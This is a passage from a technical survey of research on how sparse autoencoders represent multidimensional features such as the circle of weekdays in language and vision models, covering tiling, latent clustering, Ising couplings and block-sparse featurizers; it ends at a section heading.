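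Real dictionaries are unlikely to meet the condition. For a plane, the limit on the absolute cosine between latents is 0.33. Seven latents evenly spaced around a circle have neighbours with a cosine of 0.62, so a single circle tiled this way anywhere in the dictionary breaks the condition. A compactly captured circle also breaks the condition if it is centred on the origin, because non-negative latents need at least three directions to reach every point on it, and among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5.

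### A benchmark with known manifolds

To see what training does in practice, Bhalla and colleagues made data from 48 known manifolds, with six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They scaled the manifolds to the same average size and placed each in its own randomly oriented flat subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest latents, on two million of these points. Each SAE had 512 latents, and K ranged from 3 to 25.

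For a manifold whose enclosing space has k dimensions, the test kept the k latents whose directions explained most of the manifold's variance, switched off the rest and measured how much of the manifold's true contribution remained. At low K, the manifolds were shattered, and unrelated manifolds shared latents. At intermediate K, compact groups of latents appeared. At high K, many redundant latents were active at each point.

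The best K depends on the measure. The reconstruction score peaked near 4, but the latents separated most cleanly by manifold at about 8 to 16. The second range fits better with the enclosing spaces, which average about 2.6 dimensions, so four manifolds need ten or eleven signed coordinates. The benchmark is easier than a language model in that its enclosing spaces total 126 dimensions, few enough to fit side by side in the 128 available, although their random orientations make them overlap.

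### Latents in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five SAE architectures on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of general text and dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They repeated the test on manifolds such as temperature, age, colour and the days of the week. Explained variance rose as they allowed more latents, and levelled off only "well beyond" the dimension of the enclosing space. They give no exact number for the plateau, but say a diluted manifold often involves ten times as many latents as its enclosing space has dimensions. Their curve averages over manifolds and architectures, so it could hide individual cases of compact capture.

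They also plotted tuning curves, a tool from neuroscience that shows how strongly a unit responds to each value of a variable. For the years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the final digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. If the helix of years makes one turn per decade, a final-digit latent covers one side of the helix along its whole length, rather than a single stretch of time. Thirty latents, ten for the digit and twenty for the decade, could identify any of 200 years.

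Temperature looks more like ordinary tiling. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same research, describes a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that responds at one end of the manifold and a latent for extreme heat that responds at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the two latents belong to one ordered feature.

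### The geometry each encoder assumes

How latents divide a manifold also depends on the type of SAE. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the space around the circle of days and coloured each by its most active latent. TopK SAEs divided the space into regions by angle, while standard SAEs divided it with flat boundaries.

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) use the encoder to derive the shape of the region where a latent is active. A ReLU latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each latent. Such a latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK latent is active only when its value is among the K largest, so its region is a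 union of pyramid-like wedges, which suits concepts that differ in angle. K is also the same for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same dimension.

A flat boundary can separate Monday from the other six days on the circle of days. But if inputs that mention no day sit at the origin, no flat boundary can separate them from all the inputs that mention one, because any half of the plane that contains all seven days also contains the origin. A single ReLU latent that uses only this plane therefore can't respond to exactly the inputs that mention a day.

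Hindupur and colleagues tested their argument on clusters of points. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent is active on all the points in a cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never more than 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. A second test used clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other types of SAE used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

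They then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which activates latents according to their distance from the input and makes the activations sum to 1. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. But SpaDE relies on distance to separate concepts, and the experiments covered only concepts that exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues prove that SAEs of this kind cannot recover the separate manifolds when an activation is a sum of points from several. Each latent is a point close to whole activations, so the latents have to cover combinations of points from the different manifolds. Two independent circles with 28 points each would need 784 combined points, compared with 56 directions in an ordinary SAE. On Llama, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while most of the other SAEs explained around 85%.

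### How tiling can use up the dictionary

Latents that tile a common manifold are not available for rare features. Michaud and colleagues treat this as an allocation problem. Suppose feature i occurs with probability pᵢ, and that giving it nᵢ latents leaves a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) whenever it occurs. If each latent serves one feature and the features' subspaces are orthogonal, the expected loss is

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N,

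and the best use of a new latent is wherever it lowers this sum the most.

On the unit circle, going from 28 latents to 29 lowers the mean error by about 0.00028. A latent for a simple on-off feature of strength 1 lowers the error by 1 each time the feature occurs. So if we ignore λ, the SAE should give the circle a 29th latent before it learns any such feature that occurs less than about once for every 3,500 occurrences of the circle.

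Michaud and colleagues assume that the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α) and that n latents reduce a feature's loss to n^−β. If α < β, the number of features learned grows in proportion to N, the SAE's total number of latents. If β < α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so a larger SAE uses a larger share of its latents to tile manifolds. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, with α = 0.5 and β much smaller, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

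The circle is a fairly mild case, because its error falls as 1/N², which makes β equal to 2. The error falls more slowly on surfaces with more dimensions. Halving the spacing between latents on a D-dimensional surface takes 2^D times as many latents, so β for the reconstruction error is about 2/D. In SAEs trained on hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of only about 0.05 for the total loss.

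They are less certain about α. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, latent frequencies sorted from highest to lowest fall with a slope of −0.57 or −0.74 on logarithmic axes. They take this to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1+α), so α would be negative and these SAEs would be in the harmless case. The frequencies are weak evidence either way, because tiling would change how often latents are active. A more speculative estimate, based on the rate at which language models improve with size, gives an α of 0.07 to 0.34.

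Michaud and colleagues' best evidence against the problem comes from letting the points' distance from the origin (the radius) vary between 0.5 and 2. The loss then stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A likely reason is that a ReLU latent needs a threshold to respond to a narrow arc, and a given threshold produces that arc at only one radius. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction at radius 1, 63 degrees at radius 2, and nothing at radius 0.5. Since real features vary in strength, Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic. They found the same plateau with JumpReLU. TopK might behave differently, because scaling an activation up or down does not change which latents are largest (if their biases are zero).

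Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowded latents in Gemma Scope and found few whose nearest neighbour had a very high cosine similarity. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents were above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, the neighbours of these latents were never active. This rules out very fine tiling on a large scale. It doesn't rule out coarser tiling, because evenly spaced latents on a circle reach a cosine of 0.97 with their neighbours only when there are at least 26 of them. They leave open whether real SAEs waste much of their capacity on tiling.

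### Unstable dictionaries and brittle steering

Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling helps explain the common complaints that separate SAE training runs learn different latents and that steering with a single latent is often ineffective or brittle.

On a circle, rotating all the evenly spaced latents together leaves the average error unchanged, so two runs could settle on different rotations. Bhalla and colleagues tested a related prediction by comparing SAEs of different architectures. The latents' directions matched poorly, but the SAEs' activations matched well on points from a known manifold. This supports the instability argument less than it seems to because, as they note, any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. The activations would therefore be likely to match whatever caused the latents to differ.

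Rotation around small circles cannot fully explain why latents differ between training runs. If four or more latents are evenly spaced around a circle, each latent in one run has a counterpart in the other with a cosine of at least 0.7, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts as a match. The paper found that unstable latents do share a subspace across random seeds, but that this subspace has roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions in GPT-2.

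The steering argument is that pushing along one latent takes the activation off the manifold. Start at Monday, (1, 0), and add the direction for Tuesday, (0.62, 0.78). The result is halfway between the two days in angle, but 1.8 from the origin instead of 1. Adding three times the direction gives an angle of 39 degrees at a distance of 3.7. Larger multiples bring the angle closer to Tuesday's 51 degrees but never reach it, and they move the activation even farther from the origin. Bhalla and colleagues showed that moving between the average activations for different values works smoothly, but they did not compare this with steering along single latents.

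*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test. They steered four models towards days of the week and scored the output from 0 to 2 for relevance, fluency, instruction-following and variety. Steering with small sets of SAE latents scored between 0.54 and 1.40. On the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, it scored 1.31, while steering along a curve through the average activation for each day scored 1.93. But flat subspaces found by other methods scored 1.70 to 1.84 across the four models, so leaving the curve cannot account for most of the gap. They centred those subspaces on the average activation for the concept and the SAE subspaces on the origin, and found that the choice of centre explains much of the difference between methods.

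Crowded latents can still be useful for steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how hard they had to push each latent to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents with many close neighbours generally needed a smaller push, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.55. They suggest that pushing one latent also pushes neighbours that promote the same behaviour. That may help with refusal but not with days, because a Monday latent's neighbours promote Sunday and Tuesday.

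Steering with groups of latents brings modest gains. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) took the latents that existing methods had chosen and added others with similar directions. Success rates rose by up to 4.5 percentage points, but usually by less than 2. The tasks included changing the sentiment of a text, and nobody had established that the latents for these tasks tile a manifold. Weak steering may also depend on how people choose and use the latents, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

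## Grouping sparse autoencoder latents into subspaces

If an SAE has divided a circle among a dozen latents, their directions still span the plane that contains it. The difficulty is finding those dozen among tens of thousands. Most attempts follow a procedure that Engels and colleagues introduced for SAEs that are already trained:

1. Choose a measure of similarity between latents and calculate it for every pair.
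2. Cluster the latents by similarity.
3. Run activations through the SAE with every latent outside one cluster set to zero, skipping activations for which no latent in the cluster is active. This leaves the part of each activation that the cluster contributes.
4. Plot these partial reconstructions along their principal components, look for a shape, and score how likely it is to be a single multidimensional feature.

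One can also use the cluster only to define a subspace, then project the original activations onto that subspace. Bhalla and colleagues compared the options on days and colours, and found that this projection showed the continuous shape most faithfully.

### What counts as one feature

Two unrelated features plotted together also make a two-dimensional picture, so the last step needs a definition. Let the vector f be a feature's value, treated as a random variable over the inputs on which the feature is active. Engels and colleagues call f reducible if some rotation R and shift c split it into two shorter vectors,

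Rf + c = (a, b),

whose joint distribution has one of two forms:

- separable: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so a and b are independent;
- a mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1 and no overlap between the two terms. A fraction w of the time, b is exactly zero and only a varies.

If no combination of rotation and shift produces either form, f is irreducible. Dog breeds are a mixture if each breed has its own direction and only one breed is present at a time.

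Real activations never fit these forms exactly, so the paper replaces them with two indices. The separability index is the smallest mutual information that any rotation can achieve:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

If four equally common places lie at the corners of a square, whether a place is in the north is independent of whether it is in the east, so S is 0. For the seven idealised days, a first coordinate of 0.62 narrows the day to Tuesday or Sunday, and the mutual information is at least 1.95 bits under every rotation. However, the index can mislead for short cycles. Four seasons spaced evenly around a circle also form a square, so they score 0 and count as two independent features.

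The mixture index is the largest share of points that a narrow straight band can contain:

M(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where ε, usually 0.1, sets the width of the band. Take two features that never occur together, one with strength 1, 2 or 3 along the horizontal axis and the other with the same strengths along the vertical axis. A band along either axis contains half the points, so M is 0.5. For the seven days, no band contains more than two, so M is 0.29. For a continuous circle it would be about 0.22. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

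Engels and colleagues estimate both scores in a plane, S by trying 1,000 angles and M by gradient descent. For clusters with more dimensions, they average the scores over planes formed by successive principal components. This approximation could miss a feature that needs three dimensions at once.

### Clustering by direction

Engels and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine between latents' directions. They expected an SAE to cover a multidimensional feature with several latents, with neighbouring latents pointing in similar directions. Latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, but a chain of neighbours can connect them. If seven latents, one for each day of the week, are evenly spaced around a circle, each day has a cosine of 0.62 with the next, while Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90. Linking all pairs above 0.5 therefore joins the whole week. Five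 evenly spaced latents would stay separate, because neighbours would have a cosine of 0.31.

The method also assumes that different features occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces, which is much less restrictive than requiring exact orthogonality. The paper proves that the number of such subspaces can grow exponentially with d, although the exponent in the proof shrinks with the square of the subspaces' dimension.

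In a toy test with two circles in orthogonal planes, only one of them active at a time, clustering the latents into two groups recovered both circles almost exactly. The language models were a harder test:

| | GPT-2 Small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 7 | 8 |
| Latents | About 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clusters | 1,000 | About 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected by eye | About 500 | About 2,000 |
| Circles found | Days, months, years of the 20th century | Days, months |

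For GPT-2 they used spectral clustering, which divides the latents into a chosen number of groups by similarity. This was difficult to run on Mistral's larger dictionary, so for Mistral they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5 and took each connected set as a cluster.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component was an intensity direction that changed the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. In Mistral, the word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Engels and colleagues also showed that Mistral uses such circles for arithmetic with days and months.

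The indices would have helped with the search, but more for some circles than for others. Ranking GPT-2's clusters by S × (1 − M) puts the days 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the same two indices differently moves the months down to 105th. In Mistral, the clusters also depend on the threshold for linking latents. Nearly all latents merge into one cluster if the threshold is too low, and each ends up alone if it is too high, but the days cluster persists over a fairly wide range in between.

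Engels and colleagues found only five circles in the roughly 2,500 clusters they inspected. They could not tell whether they had failed to interpret some clusters, whether most multidimensional features need more than two dimensions, whether the clustering was too weak, or whether few such features exist.

Bhalla and colleagues give reasons to doubt that clustering latents by cosine similarity will recover manifolds. Latents that act as coordinates for a manifold can be orthogonal, with a cosine of zero. Latents for distant regions of a manifold can also point in quite different directions, so clustering has to connect them through a chain of similar latents, and a single weak similarity breaks the chain. Latents can also be very similar without revealing a manifold. Michaud and colleagues found that many of the active latents with a nearly identical but inactive neighbour respond to single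 digits or letters. They wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold with these latents before some of them became inactive, but they have no firm explanation.

### Clustering by co-occurrence

The alternative is to group latents by when they are active. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) scored each pair of latents by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They then removed weak links until the largest cluster had at most 200 latents.

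In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, this produced a cluster of eight latents whose activations form a ring of days in the right order. Seven latents respond to one day each. The eighth, which the post calls a hub, is active on any day that has no space before it, though on its own it looks like a second latent for Tuesday. The hub probably holds the cluster together, since the latents for different days have little or no overlap.

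A cluster in Gemma-2-2B has latents for "one of", "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" latents are both active, their relative strength corresponds to meanings from "many of" to "almost all of", so the two together represent values that have no latent of their own.

Co-occurrence clusters can be fairly robust to the choice of clustering algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) linked two latents in a driving model's SAE if their on-off patterns had a correlation above 0.35. This gave four clusters, of 64, 36, 34 and 27 latents, which aligned with the intended route and with speed. A second algorithm, which needs no threshold, put 94.3% of the latents in the same groups. This robustness may not carry over to language models, which have far more kinds of input than a driving model.

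### Ising couplings

Jaccard similarity cannot directly link latents that divide a manifold into separate regions, because such latents are never active together. Bhalla and colleagues treat this avoidance as evidence that they belong together. They replace each latent's activation with sᵢ = +1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

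p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j depend on each other once the states of all the other latents are known, and is zero if they are then independent.

With only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ ln( P(both) P(neither) / (P(only i) P(only j)) ).

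Suppose a Monday latent and a Tuesday latent are each active on 1% of tokens. If they were independent, both would be active on one token in 10,000, and J would be 0. If both are active on one token in 1,000, J is 0.62. If both are active on only one token in a million, J is −1.16. Latents that tile a manifold without overlapping have negative couplings because activity passes from one to the next, so they are active together less often than they would be if they were independent.

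Detecting that two latents are mutually exclusive takes a lot of data when both are rare. If each is active on one token in 10,000, they would be active together by chance only once in 100 million tokens, so never seeing them together is weak evidence that they are mutually exclusive. A third latent that is active on all the days of the week would help, because each day is common among its tokens, which makes the lack of overlap between days easier to detect.

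An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million possible couplings. The exact likelihood requires summing over every on-off pattern of the latents, so Bhalla and colleagues use pseudo-likelihood, which scores how well the model predicts each latent from the others. They choose the amount of regularisation with a criterion that penalises extra couplings. They then group the latents with Louvain clustering, a method for finding groups with unusually strong internal links. They run it on the absolute values |Jᵢⱼ|, so strong couplings of either sign can join a group. Finally, they check that a few principal components explain most of the variation within each group.

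Clusters should be clearest when their couplings are nearly all positive or nearly all negative. In dilution, where positive and negative couplings are mixed, Bhalla and colleagues do not expect well-defined groups, so they add the final check. They observed dilution in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Five similarity measures

To choose a similarity measure, Bhalla and colleagues took three latents for each of three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and compared the similarities within and between manifolds. The nine latents give only nine pairs within manifolds and 27 between them.

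| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ising coupling | Among the two clearest separations |
| Probability that one latent is active given that the other is | Among the two clearest separations |
| Pointwise mutual information | Less clear than the two above |
| Correlation of activation strengths | Did not recover the groups |
| Cosine between directions | Did not recover the groups |

This is limited evidence against clustering by direction. The latents came from a supervised selection, which elsewhere in the paper is greedy. It picks the direction that explains the most variance, removes the variance explained by that direction, and repeats. If the same procedure chose these nine latents, it would have favoured dissimilar directions, making the latents harder to group by cosine similarity.

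The comparison also does not test the main advantage of Ising couplings. Conditional probability is high only when latents are active together, so its success suggests that latents for the same manifold often were. On such latents, it seems to work about as well as Ising couplings. A test with latents that represent the same manifold but rarely activate together could distinguish the two measures.

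Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising procedure to one of their Llama SAEs, which has 32,768 latents, with an average of 64 active at a time. It recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups. It also found a manifold they had not looked for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific contexts. This last finding is the best argument for an unsupervised search, because few people would have thought to write prompts for that feature. Bhalla and colleagues do not report how many groups the procedure returned or how many they inspected, so its yield is hard to compare with that of Engels and colleagues.

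### Co-occurrence without a shared feature

Latents can be active together because their concepts tend to appear in the same texts. Fitting an Ising model filters out some of these correlations. If two latents are active together only because both tend to occur with a third, their coupling should be close to zero once the model accounts for the third. But the latents for two separate concepts that often appear together will still have a positive coupling if no other latent explains the correlation. A shared topic that no latent represents can also produce a positive coupling.

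Ambiguity can also produce clusters. Clarke and colleagues found a GPT-2 cluster for uses of the word "how", including asking questions ("how are you?") and expressing degree ("how difficult this issue is"). Several latents are active when a phrase could be read either way. The activations form a continuum that may represent the model's uncertainty between meanings, but is easy to mistake for a feature with a continuous range of values.

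Clusters can also leave out obvious members. The months cluster in GPT-2 lacks May, although the SAE has a latent for it. A cluster for number words in Gemma-2-2B covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". The latent for "one" points in a similar direction to a linear probe for number words, so clustering by direction might have included it, although clustering by co-occurrence did not.

### Dependence on the SAE

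Clarke and colleagues repeated their analysis on GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents. In wider SAEs, latents co-occurred less often, and clusters were smaller and rarer. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE has to represent a red circle by combining a "red" latent with a "circle" latent, while a larger one can learn a single latent for red circles. If so, some clusters result from the SAE's size and may not correspond to any structure in the language model.

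Sparsity has a similar effect. The cluster for amounts in Gemma-2-2B came from an SAE with about 80 active latents per token. A similar cluster from an SAE with about 22 had more distinct categories and less mixing. In the benchmark of known manifolds, Ising couplings formed clean groups only at intermediate sparsity. Nobody knows the right sparsity for a language model in advance, so a cluster that appears at several widths and sparsities is more credible than one from a single SAE.

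### Hand-picked clusters

People found the best-known examples by looking through plots. Clarke and colleagues, for instance, searched Gemma's clusters of five to seven latents for interpretable ones. Among thousands of clusters, a few may look meaningful by chance.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) dealt with this by running the same tests on random groups of latents. Levinson clustered 16,384 latents from Gemma-2-9B by the low-dimensional subspace closest to their directions, which can group latents even when they are at right angles to each other, and then looked for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. A position in a triangle can represent how much weight a model gives to each of three possibilities, such as first, second or third person.

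Thirteen clusters passed the geometric screening, compared with three random groups of matching sizes. But latents that merely tile a region can also produce a triangle, in which case the best single latent should predict the model's next token about as well as position in the triangle does. Position predicted the token better for five of the 13 clusters and none of the three random groups.

This difference is weak evidence because there were only three random groups. If five of the 16 clusters passed for reasons unrelated to the clustering, all three random groups would still fail about 29% of the time. The 13-to-3 difference at the screening stage is stronger evidence. Steering scores did not separate real clusters (0.12 to 0.42) from random groups (0.15 to 0.36). One of the two clusters that passed the prediction test most consistently was among the hardest to interpret, which suggests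 that choosing clusters by how meaningful they look could discard good candidates.

### Latents that belong to several manifolds

All the clustering methods described here put each latent in at most one group. A latent that responds to the final digit of a year might also respond to prices or page numbers. If it is placed in the group for years, the groups for prices and page numbers lose part of their subspaces. If it has strong links to latents in all three groups, the clustering method can merge them into one.

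Bhalla and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of grouping latents after training, which they call "a workaround, not a solution". Overlapping groups would help assign latents to groups, but a shared latent's activation would still combine information from several manifolds. Goodfire therefore considers new architectures designed to find manifolds during training more promising.

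## Training with subspaces as the basic unit

The groupings in the previous section all start from latents that an SAE has learned individually. We can instead train an autoencoder whose dictionary consists of subspaces. Each entry is a block of a few directions that switch on or off together. When a block is active, each of its directions can contribute any amount, positive or negative. A two-dimensional block could represent the whole circle of days. The norm of its coordinates (their length as a vector) would measure how strongly a day is present, and their angle would identify which day it is.

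### From a few active features to a penalty on blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, derive this design from the additive mixture of manifolds. They add the assumption that each manifold lies in a subspace with b dimensions, so that

x = Σ D_g z_g + noise.

The b columns of D_g are perpendicular unit vectors, and z_g holds the coordinates of a point in subspace g. If the feature is absent, z_g is zero.

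Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and that a present feature is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction. The most probable coordinates for a given activation then follow from three contributions to the log-probability:

- An absent feature contributes ln(1 − p).
- A present feature contributes ln p − ln V, wherever in the ball it lies.
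- The noise contributes −‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² / 2σ², plus a constant.

Adding these up, changing the sign and multiplying by σ² gives the quantity to minimise:

½‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² ln((1 − p)V / p).

Each active block adds a penalty that is the same wherever the point lies within the block, but depends on the block's size, because V grows with the number of dimensions if the ball is wide compared with the noise. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and a radius of 10, the penalty is 7.6 for a one-dimensional block, 10.3 for two dimensions and 12.9 for three. Three separate one-dimensional blocks would add 22.8, so a feature that needs three dimensions gets a smaller penalty as a single block. The exact values shouldn't be taken too seriously, since the derivation compares a probability (of absence) with a probability density (of a position), and densities depend on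 the choice of units.

Other distributions inside the ball give other penalties, but a penalty that treats the subspace as the unit can depend only on the norm of z_g, because a subspace has no preferred axes. If we rotate a block's directions and rotate the coordinates to match, the contribution D_g z_g stays the same. A point with coordinates (5, 0) on one pair of axes might have coordinates (3, 4) on another. The sum of absolute values, a common SAE penalty, is 5 in the first case and 7 in the second, while the norm is 5 in both. A rotation can turn any vector into any other of the same norm, so the penalty must be the same for both.

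### Shrinking a block without turning it

Finding the best set of active blocks is NP-hard in general, so practical methods approximate it. One approximation shrinks every block towards zero:

z_g → max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0) z_g.

With a threshold θ of 1, the block code (3, 4) has norm 5, so the operation multiplies it by 0.8, giving (2.4, 3.2), which has norm 4 and the same angle, 53.1 degrees. A block with a norm below 1 becomes zero. Coordinate-wise shrinkage would instead subtract 1 from each coordinate, giving (2, 3), at an angle of 56.3 degrees. On the circle of days the angle identifies the day, so shrinking the coordinates separately changes the feature's value as well as its strength. The distortion is worst for points near an axis. For example, (4.9, 0.9) becomes (3.9, 0), which is on the axis.

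A ReLU on each coordinate causes a similar problem because it restricts a two-dimensional block to the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. Block-sparse methods therefore allow negative coordinates and apply their nonlinearity only to the block's norm.

### Three block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues call their autoencoders block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) and built three versions:

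| Version | Encoder | Which blocks are active | Directions within a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Learned separately from the decoder | The k with the largest norm | Free, with a limit on their overall size |
| Grassmannian | The decoder's transpose, times one learned number | The k with the largest norm | Perpendicular, with length 1 |
| Group lasso | Learned separately from the decoder | Those that remain above zero after shrinkage | Free |

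All three minimise reconstruction error. The group lasso version adds a penalty on the sum of the block norms and learns a threshold for each block, so the number of active blocks varies between inputs. In the Grassmannian version, the norm of a block's coordinates equals the length of its contribution to the reconstruction, which makes norms comparable between blocks. Training gradually pulls the directions away from right angles, and resetting them every 20 steps was enough to correct this.

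To test the three versions on known features, Fel and colleagues placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them line segments and half curved manifolds, and added up four at a time. They matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured R², the share of the feature's variance that this block reconstructed. The BSFs averaged 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.99 for a calculation given the true active subspaces. A TopK SAE reached about 0.53, even though it could use as many latents per feature as the feature had dimensions.

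The test favours BSFs because its data came from the model they assume. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, repeated it with nearly the same set-up and got only 0.77 from the Grassmannian version. Fel and colleagues had reported each method at its best settings from a sweep, which may explain part of the gap. Blocks still did better than an SAE, which scored 0.36, or 0.65 at best when its latents were grouped after training. When Jerpelea and Ananthram made certain features tend to occur together, the BSF stayed at 0.77 while the best grouping method fell to 0.59. Training with blocks avoids the grouping step, where such associations are misleading.

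### SMIXAE and its repair

Francel's SMIXAE, a 2026 method for finding manifolds in language models, also uses multidimensional units. It maps the activation to a large set of values, applies a LeakyReLU (which scales down negative values instead of removing them) and divides the result among a set of experts. Each expert compresses its share to a few coordinates. SMIXAE then keeps the experts with the largest norms across a batch of inputs and decodes their coordinates.

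On the test with 128 features, SMIXAE scored about 0.71. Fel and colleagues removed the LeakyReLU and chose the active experts separately for each input, which raised the score to 0.85. They made both changes together, so it is unclear how much each one helped. The repaired method selects units in the same way as the vanilla BSF but still scores lower. They tried the repair only on synthetic data, so it is unknown whether it would find better manifolds in a language model. *From Directions to Regions* describes another method with multidimensional units, which assigns an activation to one region instead of treating it as a sum. That method scored 0.38 on the same test.

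### Choosing the block size by description length

Reconstruction error cannot determine the right block size. For a fixed number of active blocks, larger blocks supply more coordinates, and the reconstruction keeps improving. Fel and colleagues instead ask how many bits it would take to transmit an activation to within a chosen error. The total is

bits for which blocks are active + bits for their coordinates + bits for the residual + a share of the bits for the dictionary.

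Blocks save the most bits on the first term, which records which blocks are active. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 three-dimensional blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while specifying which 30 of 3,000 latents are active in an SAE with the same number of directions takes about 239. A coordinate with variance v takes ½ log₂(1 + v/δ) bits, where δ is the allowed error, so a coordinate with variance 15δ takes 2 bits. Larger blocks need more bits for the coordinates and fewer for the residual, and the best block size balances the two.

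The allowed error should depend on how the activations will be used. Fel and colleagues rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely and measured performance on three tasks. Image classification and segmentation barely got worse until R² fell below 0.8, while depth estimation required an R² of about 0.9.

They then trained 288 BSFs on DINOv3. At the 0.8 level, the Grassmannian version needed fewer bits with blocks than with single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. For the vanilla version, the best block size was between one and three, so in some settings an ordinary dictionary did as well or better. The minima are shallow, and Fel and colleagues trust the general trend more than any particular size. The description-length formula also ignores any shape in the distribution of a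 block's coordinates. A point on a circle of known radius can be described by its angle alone, so the formula overestimates the bits needed for curved features.

*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) applies a similar cost estimate to models that predict driving scenes. With blocks of four dimensions, doubling or quadrupling a dictionary of 1,024 blocks improved none of the paper's measures.

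### How many dimensions a concept uses

A block may use fewer dimensions than it has. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, which compares a block's total variation with its variation in the strongest direction. In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even for blocks of 16 dimensions. Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that most concepts in vision models are two- to four-dimensional, and suggest that this is because images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

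That conclusion depends on the measure, because stable rank gives little weight to weak directions. Entropy-based effective rank, which gives them more weight, was about 10 for the 16-dimensional vanilla and Grassmannian blocks. It was below 3 for the group lasso version, whose shrinkage concentrates each block on a few directions. The data therefore better support describing the blocks as having a few strong dimensions than as having three dimensions.

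Both numbers can also differ from the feature's intrinsic dimension. In InceptionV1, an older image model, researchers had found separate neurons for curves at different orientations. Fel and colleagues found one block that was active at every orientation. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed loop, which has one intrinsic dimension. But the loop goes around once in one plane (59% of the variance), twice in a second (18%) and three times in a third (12%), so capturing 89% of the variance takes six dimensions.

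All these results come from vision models. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity, applied directly, is the wrong assumption for language or video. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the comparison with SAEs to robot models that take in images and language, but the main evidence for text models comes from a separate method.

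### Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders

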